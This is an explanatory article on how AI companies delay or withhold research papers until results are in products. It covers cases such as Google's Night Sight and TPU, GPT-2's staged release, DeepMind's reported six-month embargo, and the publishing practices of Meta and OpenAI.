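# Publication Delay at AI Labs: Holding Back Research Papers Until the Results Are in Products

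## What it means to delay a paper until the product ships

Publication delay is the practice of keeping a research result unpublished for some time after its researchers know that it works. One artificial intelligence (AI) company may hold a finished paper for a fixed number of months. Another may wait until its engineers have built the method into a product, such as a camera app or a search engine, or may never publish it. While the method is unpublished, customers can use it in products, but nobody outside the company can read about it, test it or build on it.

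Secrecy of this kind is ordinary in most industries, but it is controversial in AI because the field has strong academic roots and companies now do so much of its research. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) reviews earlier work on that shift and reports that about 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry and that companies built all ten of the largest models of 2023. University researchers who want to know how such a model works depend heavily on what the company chooses to publish.

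### From internal result to public paper

An AI paper usually begins as an internal draft that sets out the method and experiments for colleagues to criticise. Companies then put the draft through publication review, where they approve, change, delay or refuse it. Depending on the firm, managers, patent lawyers and product teams may have a say.

After approval, the authors usually post a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. In AI they nearly always use arXiv, an online archive whose moderators screen submissions but do not referee them. They also send the paper to a conference or journal for peer review, in which independent experts assess it, ask for changes and recommend for or against publication. Some authors also put their code, data or trained model online, on the same day or months later. A company can also skip outside review and publish a technical report, which is its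 own document about a system. A technical report can look exactly like a paper, but no referee has had a chance to request missing information.

Publication lets other people check the work by reproducing or replicating it. To reproduce a result is to get it again using the original code, data and model, while to replicate it is to get it using one's own materials. Rerunning the original program will expose a miscalculated table, but only a replication can show whether the effect depends on some quirk of the original data. A product on its own allows neither kind of check. For example, a phone's owner can take a thousand night photographs without learning what rule set the exposure time. Sharing code doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce a result either. Houssard summarises studies across several fields, which found that the code academics share is mostly badly maintained and often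 does not run.

Publication also settles priority, the credit for finding a result first, which normally goes to whoever makes the result public first. A researcher whose employer holds back a result for a year can therefore lose that credit to someone who found it later but published it first.

Sociologists usually trace the ideals behind these habits to four norms of science that Merton (1942) set out in *The Normative Structure of Science*. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it, and disinterestedness means that scientific institutions restrain the pursuit of private advantage. The other two norms bear directly on delay. One is "communism", by which Merton meant shared ownership. In a passage that Hillmert (2021) quotes in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, Merton wrote that findings "are a product of social collaboration and are assigned to the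 community". Discoverers keep the recognition but don't own the finding. The other norm, organised scepticism, means that scientists should withhold belief until they have examined the evidence, and peer review makes that examination routine.

Delaying a paper conflicts with both norms. While the company waits, other scientists cannot use the finding, which goes against shared ownership. They also cannot examine a claim that customers may already rely on, which goes against scepticism. A lab can share a finding before it has been refereed by posting a preprint, or have it scrutinised without sharing it through a confidential audit, so meeting one norm does not guarantee meeting the other.

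These norms are ideals, not laws. BITSS points out in *Merton's norms and the Scientific Ethos* that Merton inferred them from scientists' common practices and attitudes, and that no formal code exists. Senior people in industry still appeal to them. In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in a public quarrel with Elon Musk that research counts as science only if it is correct and reproducible. He said this requires publishing it in enough detail, having reviewers check it, and making it widely available. Houssard quotes the exchange as a restatement of Merton. By LeCun's standard, a method that exists only inside a product is not yet science.

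### Three dates

Most cases of delay come down to three dates. Let R be the day on which people inside the company know the result, S the day on which the company ships it in a product, and P the day on which the full paper becomes public. A launch announcement does not count as P; the paper has to carry enough detail for outsiders to assess the method. The total delay is then

P − R = (S − R) + (P − S)

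and publication is product-first when S comes before P. Four terms describe what companies do with these dates.

| Term | What the company does | In terms of the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo | Forbids release of a finished paper for a fixed period | P falls at least that long after the paper is finished |
| Product-first publication | Publishes the paper on a method only after the method is in use in a product | S comes before P |
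| Partial disclosure | Announces a result but leaves out details needed to check or repeat it | An announcement comes out, but P is later or never arrives |
| Withholding | Keeps a result unpublished with no date set for release | P has no date |

The four can overlap. Google, which now holds back some of its AI papers, could in principle embargo a paper, ship the method during the embargo, and describe it loosely in a blog post on launch day. Even a peer-reviewed article can be a partial disclosure. In 2024, Google DeepMind published its AlphaFold 3 paper, on predicting protein structures, without the code.

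R is hard to establish because companies rarely reveal when they got a result, and because the date itself is hard to define. A team may see a promising experiment in March, a convincing one in June and a version robust enough for customers the following January, and any of these could count as the date of the result. Outsiders therefore mostly measure P − S, the time from shipping to publication. Since a company cannot ship a result before it has one, P − S can never exceed the total delay, and it may be much shorter. If a company kept a method to itself for two years, shipped it and published a month later, P − S would be one month, although the total delay was 25 months.

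The ship date, S, can also be hidden. A company can start using a method on its servers without announcing it, and users may have no way to tell that anything has changed. A survey of published papers also distorts the average delay, because it leaves out withheld results, which have the longest delays and no publication date, P.

The order of the dates is also not evidence of motive, because writing a paper takes months and a team with a launch to finish may write it afterwards. An embargo in the strict sense can begin only once the paper is finished, and that happens somewhere between R and P. Companies seldom announce the date, but manuscripts sometimes contain details that can be dated, as both of the following examples do.

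### Night Sight: shipped in 2018, published in 2019

Night Sight is a mode in the camera app of Google's Pixel phones that takes clean, colourful pictures in near darkness without a flash. *Google Rolls Out Night Sight Tech to Improve Quality of Low-Light Photos* (Shilov, 2018) reported the start of its rollout on 14 November 2018, the day it began. *Handheld Mobile Photography in Very Low Light* (Liba, Murthy and colleagues, 2019) gave the full account in a preprint dated 24 October 2019, and appeared in *ACM Transactions on Graphics* that November. The gap between the rollout and the preprint, P − S, is 344 days. Google gave no date for the first working version, so R is unknown.

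Users had the feature itself for those eleven months, on all three generations of Pixel phone. They also had a long and fairly good explanation of the method, which two of the engineers, Levoy and Pritch (2018), published on launch day in *Night Sight*. Before the shutter press, the phone measures how much the scene is moving, a step called motion metering, and picks exposures of up to a third of a second in the hand or a full second on a tripod. It then captures a burst of 6 to 15 frames, aligns them and merges them, which averages away much of the random noise. A trained algorithm corrects the colours, and a last step darkens the shadows so that the picture still looks like night. The disclosure was generous but partial, since a rival's engineer could learn from it what Google's phones did but would have had to work out most of how they did it.

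The paper supplied much of the how. For motion metering, Liba and colleagues gave a formula that estimates the speed of movement at each point of the image:

‖v‖ ≥ |ΔI| / ‖g‖

Here v is the motion between two frames, ΔI is the change in brightness at a point, and g is the rate at which brightness varies across the image there. If brightness changes a lot at a point where it varies little across the image, something must have moved far. The phone discards points where g is too small relative to the noise, averages the rest, and uses recent readings to predict v_min, the least motion it can expect in the coming frames. It then aims for an exposure time of B / v_min, where B is the number of pixels of blur the designers will tolerate. On a standard collection of film sequences, the estimate was more accurate than the next fastest method and took half as long, about 3 milliseconds.

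They were equally specific about colour. Professional photographers had corrected 5,000 images by hand, and a new way of scoring errors in strongly tinted light cut the average error by just under 5% on each of three measures. The researchers also released several hundred raw bursts so that others could test their own methods on the same input.

In the launch post, Levoy and Pritch told users that autofocus begins to fail below 0.3 lux (lux measures the light falling on a surface). In the paper's section on limitations, Liba and colleagues reported that it failed almost half the time at around 0.4 lux. The post was candid for a launch post, and the two statements may not describe the same phone, but readers had to wait for the paper to learn how often autofocus failed.

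The paper did not fully describe Night Sight. Liba and colleagues declined to describe the "finishing" algorithms that turn the merged frames into a final picture, such as noise removal, dehazing and sharpening. They called these proprietary and said they were not part of the paper's contribution. That is fair, since the steps were tuned versions of ones that Google researchers had published in 2016, but anyone rebuilding Night Sight would have to guess at the tuning. The Pixel 3, the newest phone at launch, also used a different merging technique, published separately, instead of the one at the centre of the paper.

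Probably not all of the 344 days were deliberate waiting. The reference list includes a website that the authors consulted on 17 May 2019, so they were still working on the manuscript 184 days after launch. That leaves 160 days for peer review, revision and any hold. Google kept developing the product in the meantime, and in 2019 it released a version that allowed exposures of up to four minutes on the Pixel 4, according to Google Research's *Astrophotography with Night Sight on Pixel Phones*.

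### The first TPU: in use from 2015, published in 2017

The Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a chip that Google designed to run neural networks, the layered mathematical models behind most modern AI. The project began after Google's engineers calculated in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, speech recognition would double the computing demand on the company's data centres. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months.

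Here S has to be inferred, because Google deployed the chip without announcing it. According to slides that accompanied the research, *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, the project started in 2014. Adding the 15 months gives April 2015 at the earliest. On 18 May 2016 the chip's lead designer, Jouppi (2016), wrote in *Google supercharges machine learning tasks with TPU custom chip* that TPUs had been running in Google's data centres for more than a year. If both statements are exact, S falls in April or the first half of May 2015. P is 5 April 2017, when Google released the study and Jouppi (2017) announced it in *Quantifying the performance of the TPU, our first machine learning chip*. The study was presented at a computer architecture conference in late June. P − S is between 22 and 24 months.

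The TPU is also a rare case in which outsiders can estimate when the result was obtained. Jouppi wrote in 2016 that the team had applications running at speed in the data centres within 22 days of the first tested silicon. If the result dates from the day the first chips worked, deployment followed about three weeks later, and nearly the whole publication delay came after deployment. Counting from the day the design was complete would make the time before deployment longer.

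No customer had a TPU in 2015 or 2016, but people were using Google products that ran on it. By May 2016 the chip was helping to rank search results and improve Street View, and it had powered AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A year later, Jouppi added Google Photos, image search and Translate to the list.

The 2016 announcement disclosed little beyond the fact that the chip tolerated less precise arithmetic, delivered about ten times better performance per watt, and sat on a board that fitted a hard-drive slot. Two days later, Ho (2016), in *Google's Tensor Processing Unit*, complained that Google was keeping the architecture secret and wondered whether the chip was even a general-purpose computer in the mathematical sense. In January 2017, a writer for IEEE Spectrum still had to guess the chip's basic purpose, although it had been in use for well over a year. The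 writer correctly speculated that it was probably built for inference, which means running a network after training, and later recalled the guess in the magazine's *Google Details Tensor Chip Powers*.

Jouppi, Young and colleagues then disclosed many details at once. The chip's main computing component is a 256-by-256 grid of 65,536 units that each multiply and add 8-bit numbers. The paper included a block diagram, a floor plan and the main instructions. On six of Google's own applications, which represented 95% of its inference work, the chip ran about 15 to 30 times faster than the processors of its day and did 30 to 80 times more work per watt. They also published unflattering measurements. Slow memory limited four of the six applications, and the chip still drew 88% of its full power at a tenth of its full load.

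Google's silence may have hurt other researchers' work. At the same conference in 2016, 15% of the papers were about hardware for neural networks. Jouppi and colleagues cited nine of them. All nine dealt with convolutional networks, the type best known from image recognition, and only two mentioned any other type. Convolutional networks made up about 5% of Google's load. Jouppi and colleagues listed this focus as a mistake by chip architects, though there were good reasons for it, such as the prominence of those networks in competitions. Google had the figures that would have corrected the mistake but had not yet published them.

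"In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit" omits the prices Google pays for its chips, "for business reasons", and uses power consumption as a stand-in for cost. Its sources for more detail on the design include several patent applications from 2015. Outsiders could not reproduce the measurements because the programs measured were Google's production software.

This paper also contains clues to when it was written. It reports how the chips' workload was divided in July 2016 and cites a private communication of 4 November 2016. The manuscript was therefore still being revised five months before its release, and peer review had to fit into those months. Google ran and measured the chip and finished the write-up late, so for most of the two years it had no finished paper to hold back, although the effect on readers in 2016 was the same as if it had.

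### Staged release, press embargoes and software flaws

In a staged release, the developer publishes the paper but holds back the model. The best-known case is GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that continues a text by predicting the next word. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI published *Better language models and their implications* (2019) with a technical paper and a small version of the model. It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion adjustable parameters, along with the training code and the dataset, because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. Larger versions followed in May and August. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) dates the full model's release to 5 November, 264 days after the paper.

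Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the trained GPT-2 model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote the day after the announcement that this was unusual in a community that normally shared trained models. Academic specialists in language processing had reacted mostly with hostility, and some suspected a bid for publicity. OpenAI also withheld the training code and data, so the disclosure was partial, but others could still work from the paper. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, whereas nobody outside Google could have replicated the TPU in 2016.

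The stages also let outsiders study the model while they waited for the full release. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.07 out of 10 for the version released in May, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full one. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. The company also reported no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. The credibility scores offer limited support for the release because they measure how persuasive the text is, not how much harm it does.

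A journal's press embargo is different from a company's embargo on its research. The journal sends journalists an accepted, peer-reviewed paper a few days early, on condition that they publish nothing about it before a set hour, when everyone can read the paper. This delays news coverage, usually by less than a week, but doesn't change the paper's publication date.

A closer comparison is the delay before a software flaw is made public, and OpenAI used a term from that practice when it called the GPT-2 decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure". A researcher who finds a security hole commonly tells the software's maker in private and allows time for a repair, often 90 days, before publishing the details. The "zero-day" in Howard's title is a hole that attackers can use before any repair exists. The delay protects users from a specific danger and has a natural end, when the repair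 is ready. The researcher is also usually an outsider whose deadline puts pressure on a company that might prefer silence, whereas an AI company that delays a paper about its own method sets its own deadline and can change it.

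## How Google decides what to publish and when

The full text of Google's publication rules does not appear to be public. Outsiders have pieced the rules together from two newspaper reports that relied on unnamed employees and from a few on-the-record remarks by senior researchers. In all of these accounts, Google has held back more of its AI research since early 2023, but they are incomplete on who decides, which papers have to wait and when the wait starts.

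### The transformer paper

In June 2017, Google researchers published "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, a neural network for handling text. Most translation networks of the time read a sentence one word after another. A transformer takes in all the words at once, calculates how much every other word bears on each one, and uses those weights to build up the meaning of the sentence. Working in parallel made training much faster. The researchers described the network layer by layer and shared their code. Their best translation model took three and a half days to train on eight graphics processors, so any well-equipped lab could repeat the work.

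OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer (the T in GPT) in 2018. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had no public chatbot to compete with it.

Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, has said he doesn't regret publishing it. In the interview *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether Google should have kept the idea to itself. Shazeer replied that Google probably needed to see what other companies did with the transformer before it understood how big the opportunity was. He also thought the gains from AI would be large enough for everyone to share. Then he added, "So these days we do publish a little less of what we're doing."

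Publication was only part of the reason Google fell behind. Google was also cautious about releasing its own chatbot, which gave OpenAI time to use the method in the paper. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, told Patel in the same conversation that Google had an internal chatbot called Meena before ChatGPT came out, and that employees stuck at home during the pandemic liked chatting with it over lunch. Google held it back because it got facts wrong and sometimes said offensive things, which seemed like serious faults to a search company. Dean conceded that Google had not quite appreciated how useful a chatbot could be for tasks people wouldn't use a search engine for, such as drafting a note to the vet.

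### February 2023: papers wait for products

For years Jeff Dean had run Google's research division rather like a university and encouraged staff to publish. The division's website listed nearly 500 studies since 2019. At a quarterly meeting in February 2023, he told staff to hold off sharing their work with the outside world. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers.

The Washington Post reported the meeting that May, and Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* reproduces the key passage. According to two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting, Dean told the staff that Google would now take advantage of its own discoveries, "sharing papers only after the lab work had been turned into products". The quoted words are the reporters' summary of what the two people said. The newspaper also interviewed 11 current and former employees, but it cited them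 for the broader point that Google had overhauled its AI operations to launch products quickly, not for Dean's instruction.

This is product-first publication with no time limit. Taken literally, the instruction would also stop Google from publishing anything that never becomes a product, such as a theorem or a failed experiment. Google went on publishing theoretical work after 2023, so the instruction must have been narrower than its wording suggests, or managers must have made exceptions.

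The wording also leaves open what counts as a product, which could change the length of a delay by years. In October 2019, Google announced that its search engine was using BERT, a language model built on the transformer. It released its public chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. If the rule had existed in 2017, Google would have held the transformer paper for a little over two years if the search engine counted, or nearly six if only the chatbot did.

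Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, a London lab that Google had bought in 2014, said in an interview published in January 2023 that AI companies would have to start thinking about "freeloaders". He meant people who read published research but contribute none of their own, and he included some governments.

### The merger and the approval process

In April 2023, between Dean's meeting and the Post's report, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the part of its research division that had done much of the work on the transformer. Hassabis became head of the combined lab, Google DeepMind, and Dean became Google's chief scientist. Many of the people Dean had addressed in February had a new boss by the time the public heard about his instruction, and it is unclear whether the instruction still applied to them. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* traces the tighter publication rules to the merger, but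 the February meeting shows that the change had begun in at least one half of the new lab before then.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can make AI models misbehave, has given the best on-the-record account of what happened afterwards. He joined Google Brain in 2018 and left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, a rival, in March 2025. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over the past several years. He blamed DeepMind's leadership but praised the managers he dealt with day to day.

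Carlini said his disagreement with the leadership came down to his beliefs that research on security flaws should be open by default and that scientific papers should be free of public-relations "puff" and the careful hedging found in legal documents. His complaint about hedging suggests that publication review at DeepMind affected how papers were worded as well as whether they came out. This is an inference, because he kept the details of his complaints private, saying he saw no compelling public interest in airing them. He did not mention an embargo or holding papers back until their results were in products.

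He wrote that from outside it might look as if he had been publishing just fine, but he had managed it only because he was willing to "just force my way through", regardless of the rules. A researcher's publication count can stay high even as each paper becomes harder to publish, and it doesn't reflect colleagues who gave up trying.

### Dean's account of the choices

Dean's conversation with Patel, published in February 2025, contains the fullest description of the policy by someone with authority over it. Dean mentioned attending NeurIPS, a large AI conference, "last week". NeurIPS met in December 2024, so he was describing Google's practice at the end of that year.

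Dean described a trade-off. At one extreme, Google publishes exactly what it is doing right away. At the other, it takes a result through further research and into Gemini, its family of AI models, and never publishes it. Google publishes some work openly to advance the field. Work that is interesting but important for improving products goes into the products first. Google then decides between a proper paper, for which Dean gave the example of Night Sight, and "kind of a lightweight discussion of it, but maybe not every last detail". Dean said Google might not publish "some things we think are super critical".

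Google decides after launch whether to publish work in the product group. An embargo has an end date, but a team whose method has just gone into Gemini may have none, and may not know whether it will ever be allowed to write a full paper.

Dean's account is milder than the instruction the Post attributed to him two years earlier, since it leaves room for immediate publication. Google may have relaxed the rule, or the two people who summarized the meeting may have left out some qualifications. Dean may also have meant only work on language models in February 2023 and all of Google's research in the interview. His example of a camera feature from 2018 slightly supports that last reading, because it shows he was describing habits older than the instruction. He did not tell Patel who makes these decisions or how long they take.

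### The six-month embargo

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind research scientists, reported that the lab had made it harder to publish studies about AI by adding tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers related to generative AI.

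All seven scientists said publishing had become harder. Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Gemini look bad compared with other models. Two people said researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. The newspaper didn't say how many of the scientists mentioned the embargo.

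One current researcher described how much the lab's approach to publishing had changed since 2017: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

Other outlets soon repeated the six-month figure with slightly different wording. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary from the same day, applies it to "certain papers", while ITdaily reports that papers sometimes waited "up to" six months. ITdaily's wording makes six months a maximum, but the extract from the original report supports a fixed wait. All these outlets took the figure from the Financial Times, so they don't provide independent evidence for it.

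It isn't clear from the reports what makes a paper strategic, or when the six months begin, which could be when the authors finish a draft, ask for approval or get it. It's also unclear whether authors can submit a paper to a conference during the embargo. Reviewers read submissions in confidence, and at the big AI conferences several months usually pass between submission and presentation, so an embargo that allowed submission would delay the authors much less than one that forbade it.

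Outsiders could look for signs of an embargo in the papers, such as a reference list that stops six months before the paper came out. Peer review leaves the same gap, though, so this method would work only with a large number of preprints.

DeepMind acknowledged in its reply that the policy had changed. It said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. joshuaberkowitz.us' *Shifting Tides*, which summarises the report, adds that DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that it presented the changes as helping researchers learn early which work they could publish, so that they wasted less effort on the rest. Neither point contradicts the scientists, because a lab can publish hundreds of papers and still delay the few that competitors most want to read. And if DeepMind can tell a team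 early on that its work is unpublishable, some results are barred from publication before anyone has written them up.

The reported embargo applied to strategic papers on generative AI, and the scientists' examples concerned Gemini and its competitors, so critics outside Google may have read too much into the report. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a Norwegian AI start-up, said it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. But DeepMind had already decided to leave out the AlphaFold 3 code a year before the report.

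### One imaginary paper

In this invented example, a DeepMind team finds a way for Gemini to write long answers using a third less computing power. The team has convincing results on 1 March and a finished draft on 1 May. Most of the steps below come from the accounts above, and the rest are marked as guesses.

Someone first has to classify the paper. Unnamed scientists described a "strategic" category, and DeepMind's promise of early clarity suggests that this sorting happens while the research is still under way. It is not known who does it. This paper would very probably count as strategic, because it describes a cheaper way to run a chatbot, which is generative AI work that any competitor could copy.

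The researchers then have to convince several staff members, two people told the Financial Times. It is also undocumented who these staff members are, although managers responsible for Gemini are an obvious guess. If they approve the paper on 1 July and Google's engineers put the method into Gemini on 1 October, the earliest date for a full paper depends on which rule applies.

| What holds the paper back | Earliest full paper | Basis |
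|---|---|---|
| Approval alone | 1 July | Approval by several people: two unnamed sources. Open publication of some work: Dean, by name |
| An embargo that starts with the finished draft | 1 November | Six months: unnamed scientists. Starting point: inferred |
| An embargo that starts with approval | 1 January | Six months: unnamed scientists. Starting point: inferred |
| The launch in Gemini | 1 October, if Google chooses a full paper | Dean, by name |
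| A decision that the method is critical | Never | Dean, by name |

The embargo and the wait for a product might also apply together. The Financial Times' sources described the embargo without linking it to product launches, and Dean described the wait for products without mentioning six months, so this combination is an inference. If F is the day the authors finish the paper and the embargo starts then, the publication date would have to satisfy

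P ≥ max(F + 6 months, S)

where S is again the day the product ships. In the example the paper could come out on 1 November, eight months after the result but only one month after the launch.

The formula also implies that waiting for a launch is riskier for the authors than waiting out an embargo, because an embargo ends on a known day and launches can slip. Google presented its Gemini 3.5 Pro model in May 2026 and promised to release it the following month. According to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, the model missed that target and another in mid-July, and was still unreleased in August. There is no evidence that any paper was waiting for it. But if the paper on the imaginary method had been waiting for a launch that slipped from October to February, the paper would have slipped to February too, long after a six-month embargo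 had ended.

After the launch, Google would still have to choose whether to publish a full paper or a less detailed description. In a description, Google might tell customers that answers now cost less and name the general technique, but leave out the settings and comparisons that another lab would need to check the claim. That would be partial disclosure, and Google might never publish the full paper.

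### Hassabis in January 2026, and the months since

In January 2026 Hassabis confirmed the motive in an interview with Albergotti (2026), *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. They discussed how companies now keep research private that they might once have shared. "There's so much commercial pressure," Hassabis said, and so "some of those things can't be shared quite as openly anymore". He called this a shame but understandable.

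Hassabis was talking about the whole industry and did not mention an embargo, so his remark can't confirm any particular rule at DeepMind. It does show that, nine months after the Financial Times report, the lab's chief executive accepted commercial pressure as a reason for sharing less. He also seemed to think the secrecy slows progress, though he did not estimate by how much. People at other leading labs usually tell Albergotti that it makes little difference, because researchers change employers so often that unpublished findings spread anyway.

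On 5 August 2026, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs the lab and reports directly to Pichai. Dean left to start a company, which he suggested might make decisions that did not purely serve its financial interests, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

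The announcement did not mention publication policy. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. A Google spokesperson disputed that and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. That autonomy could include decisions about publishing papers, but Google has not said that it does.

Later that month, Nolan (2026) described the embargo and the stricter review again in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, an article about staff departures that cites the 2025 Financial Times report and DeepMind's reply to it. She reported no reversal, and none seems to have become public by early December 2026. That is weak evidence that the embargo still applies. Google never announced the embargo, so it could drop or lengthen it without telling anyone. Dean and Hassabis, the two executives who spoke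 most openly about publishing less, no longer run the research they were describing.

### What rests on unnamed sources

Named sources have confirmed that Google publishes less than it used to, that it holds some papers until their results are in products and never publishes others, and that approval to publish became harder to get at DeepMind. Only anonymous sources have given more specific details, including Dean's February 2023 instruction, the six-month delay, the "strategic" label and the need to convince several colleagues.

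The two newspapers' accounts, which rely on unnamed sources, fit well with what Dean, Shazeer and Carlini said openly. But scientists whose papers a company has held up have reason to describe its process at its worst, and readers can't tell which of the seven had first-hand knowledge of the embargo. An executive speaking on the record has reason to describe the process favorably, which may be why Shazeer's "a little less" sounds much milder than a researcher's remark that the transformer paper would be unthinkable today.

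Employees also have good reasons to stay anonymous. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported in November that staff in DeepMind's London office were increasingly frustrated with legally binding limits on their public statements. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), some contracts forbid staff ever to criticise the company. Google has reworded its agreements for new hires and says it doesn't enforce the ban against former employees, but researchers want it to amend the older agreements too. It isn't known whether any of the newspapers' sources had signed such a contract. It also isn't known whether simply describing how DeepMind approves papers would count as criticism under one, so an employee who is unsure would be taking a risk by speaking openly.

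## What Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers publish

Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the leading Chinese developers are not known to have a fixed publication delay like Google's six-month embargo. Useful points of comparison are who approves a release, what the company holds back and for how long, and what it puts out instead of a paper, though much of this information isn't public. These companies have documented much more about when they will release a model than about when they will publish a paper.

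Some of these developers release a model's weights, the numbers set during training, of which there are often hundreds of billions. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own hardware and modify it. Lv (2026), in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*, distinguishes this from full open source, where the developer usually also discloses the training data, the complete source code and the training process. With the weights alone, a researcher can rerun the developer's tests but can't tell how the developer achieved the scores. A company can therefore release weights alongside a detailed paper or instead of one.

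### Meta

Yann LeCun set up Meta's research group, FAIR, in 2013, and for years it worked much like a university department, publishing papers and sharing code. Its standing fell in 2025. After Meta's language model Llama 4 disappointed, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, hired researchers from competitors for a separate "superintelligence" team and made Alexandr Wang chief AI officer.

In early October 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had tightened publication review at FAIR. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, six people familiar with the matter described stricter internal review before release, and some employees thought it limited their scientific freedom. Sherwood News' *Tension emerges between Meta's AI teams* describes an added layer of review and pressure on the group to work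 more on Meta's products and less for outside researchers. Both outlets were summarising the same article, so they count as one source. Neither named the new reviewers, gave the length of any delay or reported that papers must wait for a product, so the evidence for product-first publication is weaker at Meta than at Google.

LeCun reportedly objected to the new rules and considered stepping down that September. The Information also attributed this to Meta's appointment of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of the superintelligence labs. In November 2025, LeCun announced that he was leaving. He later gave the Financial Times his reasons, and The Decoder's summary of them, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, does not mention publication review. He resented having Wang over him, and he considered large language models a dead end while Meta's new recruits were committed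 to them. He suspected that people at Meta wanted him to stop saying so in public. The review may have added to his frustration, but his reported reasons don't support the claim that he resigned over it.

LeCun also complained that Meta's product teams passed over many of his researchers' new ideas for safe and proven ones. If Meta had held back every paper until its results were in products, nobody outside the company would have read about those ideas.

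Meta has continued to publish research. In November 2025, weeks after the reports about FAIR, it released SAM 3, a model that picks out objects in pictures and video, with a paper, code and weights. It has become less open with its main language models. On 8 April 2026, its superintelligence team announced its first model, Muse Spark, in a long blog post, *Introducing Muse Spark*. The model was proprietary. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break from the open Llama models, although Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow.

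The first, Muse Glimmer, came on 10 August. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta released the model, which is small enough for a laptop, with a 6,500-word essay in which Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*. A day after the release, Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* described how the model's layers worked and compared its design with that of Google's Gemma. Nobody outside Meta could do that for Muse Spark, which developers could reach only through Meta's service. Meta said it would open the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, "in the coming weeks", according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed'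 AI* (2026).

FAIR's reported turn towards products also fits the priorities of Dawn Song, whom Meta appointed in June 2026 to run AI research. In an interview with Hale (2026), *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, Song described the next frontier as agents that are "economically valuable". However, a lab can pursue that research goal and still publish.

Meta's most detailed public account of its own review covers only six mathematics papers. In *Solving Open Research Problems Together*, published on 2 October 2026, the company explained that one group of mathematicians worked on the problems with Muse Spark through the ordinary chat website, and a second group then reviewed the results. The papers mark whether people or the AI mainly drafted each passage. The reviewers were not independent referees. On one paper, they were four other members of the same team,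 who helped refine the arguments as well as check them.

That paper also shows how easily a research group can lose priority. Meta's mathematicians proved that up to about d²/4 random points in d dimensions can all lie on the surface of one ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, centred at a given point. In 100 dimensions, an ellipsoid will almost certainly pass through 2,000 points, and almost certainly not through 3,000. But three other groups had posted work on the problem in August, at least a month before Meta's paper appeared. Two of them had proved the same threshold, one as a special case of a broader result. Meta learned of their work after finishing its own and credited them in the paper. It gave no date for its proof, so it is impossible to tell whether it would have been first without the second group's review.

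### OpenAI

In its April 2018 charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It added that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, two months after its chief executive issued a newer statement, Altman (2026), *Our principles*.

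The clause is a prediction, not a rule. It sets no test that a paper has to pass and no waiting time. It mentions only safety and security, but when OpenAI cut back sharply on publishing in March 2023, it also gave a commercial reason.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's architecture and size, the hardware, the amount of computing power, how the dataset was built, and the training method. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The report disclosed little more about the model's design and training than that it was a transformer, trained on public and licensed data to predict the next word and then adjusted using people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, three years earlier, had given the model's size (175 billion parameters), its number of layers and the mix of text used to train it.

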